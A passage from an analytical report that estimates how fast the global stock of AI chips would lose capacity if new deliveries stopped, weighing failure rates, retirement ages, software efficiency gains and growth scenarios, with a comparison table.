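Old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock, so an error in their estimated service life has little effect on the estimated total. If new supply stopped, the whole stock would age, and the same error would have a much larger effect on the estimate of how many chips remain.

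The published data for the V100's generation don't seem to follow the five-year assumption either. The generation's estimated capacity at the end of 2024 was about 26% below its peak and had been flat for more than a year. Given when operators installed these chips, the bell curve would have removed about half by then, with heavy losses in the last year. Epoch AI also subtracts clusters that operators have upgraded or closed, which may explain the 26%. The published series may not include the deduction for failures.

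Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its newer database gives a "typical lifespan" of probably three to six years. It uses this range only to explain why the Nvidia figures start in 2022. Starting there is sound at almost any lifespan because earlier chips are a small part of the total. The range shouldn't be used to forecast when the present stock will fail.

### Lost chips, lost capacity and lost growth

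The share of computing capacity lost depends on which chips fail. An H100 has about three times the peak computing capacity of an A100, so losing three A100s removes about as much capacity as losing one H100. If the oldest chips fail first, the number of working chips will fall faster than their total capacity.

Capacity can shrink much more slowly than the number of chips. If operators scrapped every chip at age six and the number of chips had been growing 1.6-fold a year, 60% of the capacity but only about 36% of the chips would be left five years after supply stopped.

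Usable capacity can also fall faster than the number of working chips, because one failed chip can leave working chips in the same node idle. Moving working chips between nodes would recover most of that loss, unless simpler parts such as power supplies ran short.

Better software counteracts the loss of chips by letting the surviving ones do more. *GATE* cites estimates that the computing needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance has halved every 9 to 16 months. If that continued, the useful training work a fixed stock could do would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. Even a stock that lost 30% a year could then do 25–87% more each year.

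Software might not keep improving at that pace after a stop. Researchers made the past gains with growing computing power for experiments, but with a fixed stock, using more for experiments would leave less for serving users. The estimates also come from tests on vision and language models, so they may not apply to other work. Still, if 1–3% of chips failed each year, software would need to improve only slightly to make up for the loss.

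By far the largest effect of a stop would be to prevent further growth. The next table gives the size of the stock as a multiple of its size when deliveries end. For comparison, two columns show the stock if sales stayed at their present level or kept growing. Those two columns leave out failures.

| Years | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay level | No sales, 1% annual loss | No sales, 30% annual loss |
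|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.7 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 98 | 5.6 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

After one year without deliveries, 1% of the stock would have failed, but the stock would be 60% smaller than if growth had continued. It would be slightly more than half as large as it would have been with level sales. A company planning to use several times more computing power would notice the stop at once, but one content with what it had might not notice for years.

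Growth at 2.5-fold a year is unlikely to last five years. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It argues that frontier companies can't keep expanding at their recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Beyond the first year or two, the comparison with level sales is therefore more useful than the one with continued growth.

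Growth also explains why chip generations seem to fade so quickly. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that a generation typically falls below half of Nvidia's total capacity about four years after it is introduced. Most of that decline happens because newer chips are added. If no more were added, each generation's share would change only as chips failed.

### Which calculation fits a supply stop?

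For the first few years, the stock is best modelled as shrinking at a constant rate of 0.5–3% a year. Almost all the chips would be at ages for which some failure data exist, and owners would have little reason to scrap working ones. At that rate, 91–99% of the capacity would be left after three years.

Accounting lives don't show how fast the stock would shrink without new supply, because they are based on how long a company expects to use equipment when it can buy something better. Suppose the stock's cost is spread across ages in the same way as its capacity. With six-year straight-line depreciation, 82% of that cost would be on the books when supply stopped, 33% three years later and none after six years. At a failure rate of 1% a year, 94% of the capacity would still be working after those six years.

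The three-year retirement age is an even worse fit. A company that always wants the newest chips and has little power to spare might retire its chips that early, but if new supply stopped, it would have no new chips to replace them with. Owners who no longer wanted their chips could probably sell them, since only used chips would be available.

The fixed-age formula still shows when the stock would become older than the fleets operators have studied. Three years after a stop, 94% of the capacity would be less than six years old, an age that Summit's V100s and many of Jean Zay's GPUs reached under heavy use. After five years, that share would be 60%. After eight years, every accelerator would be at least eight years old, and a constant rate would no longer be a safe assumption.
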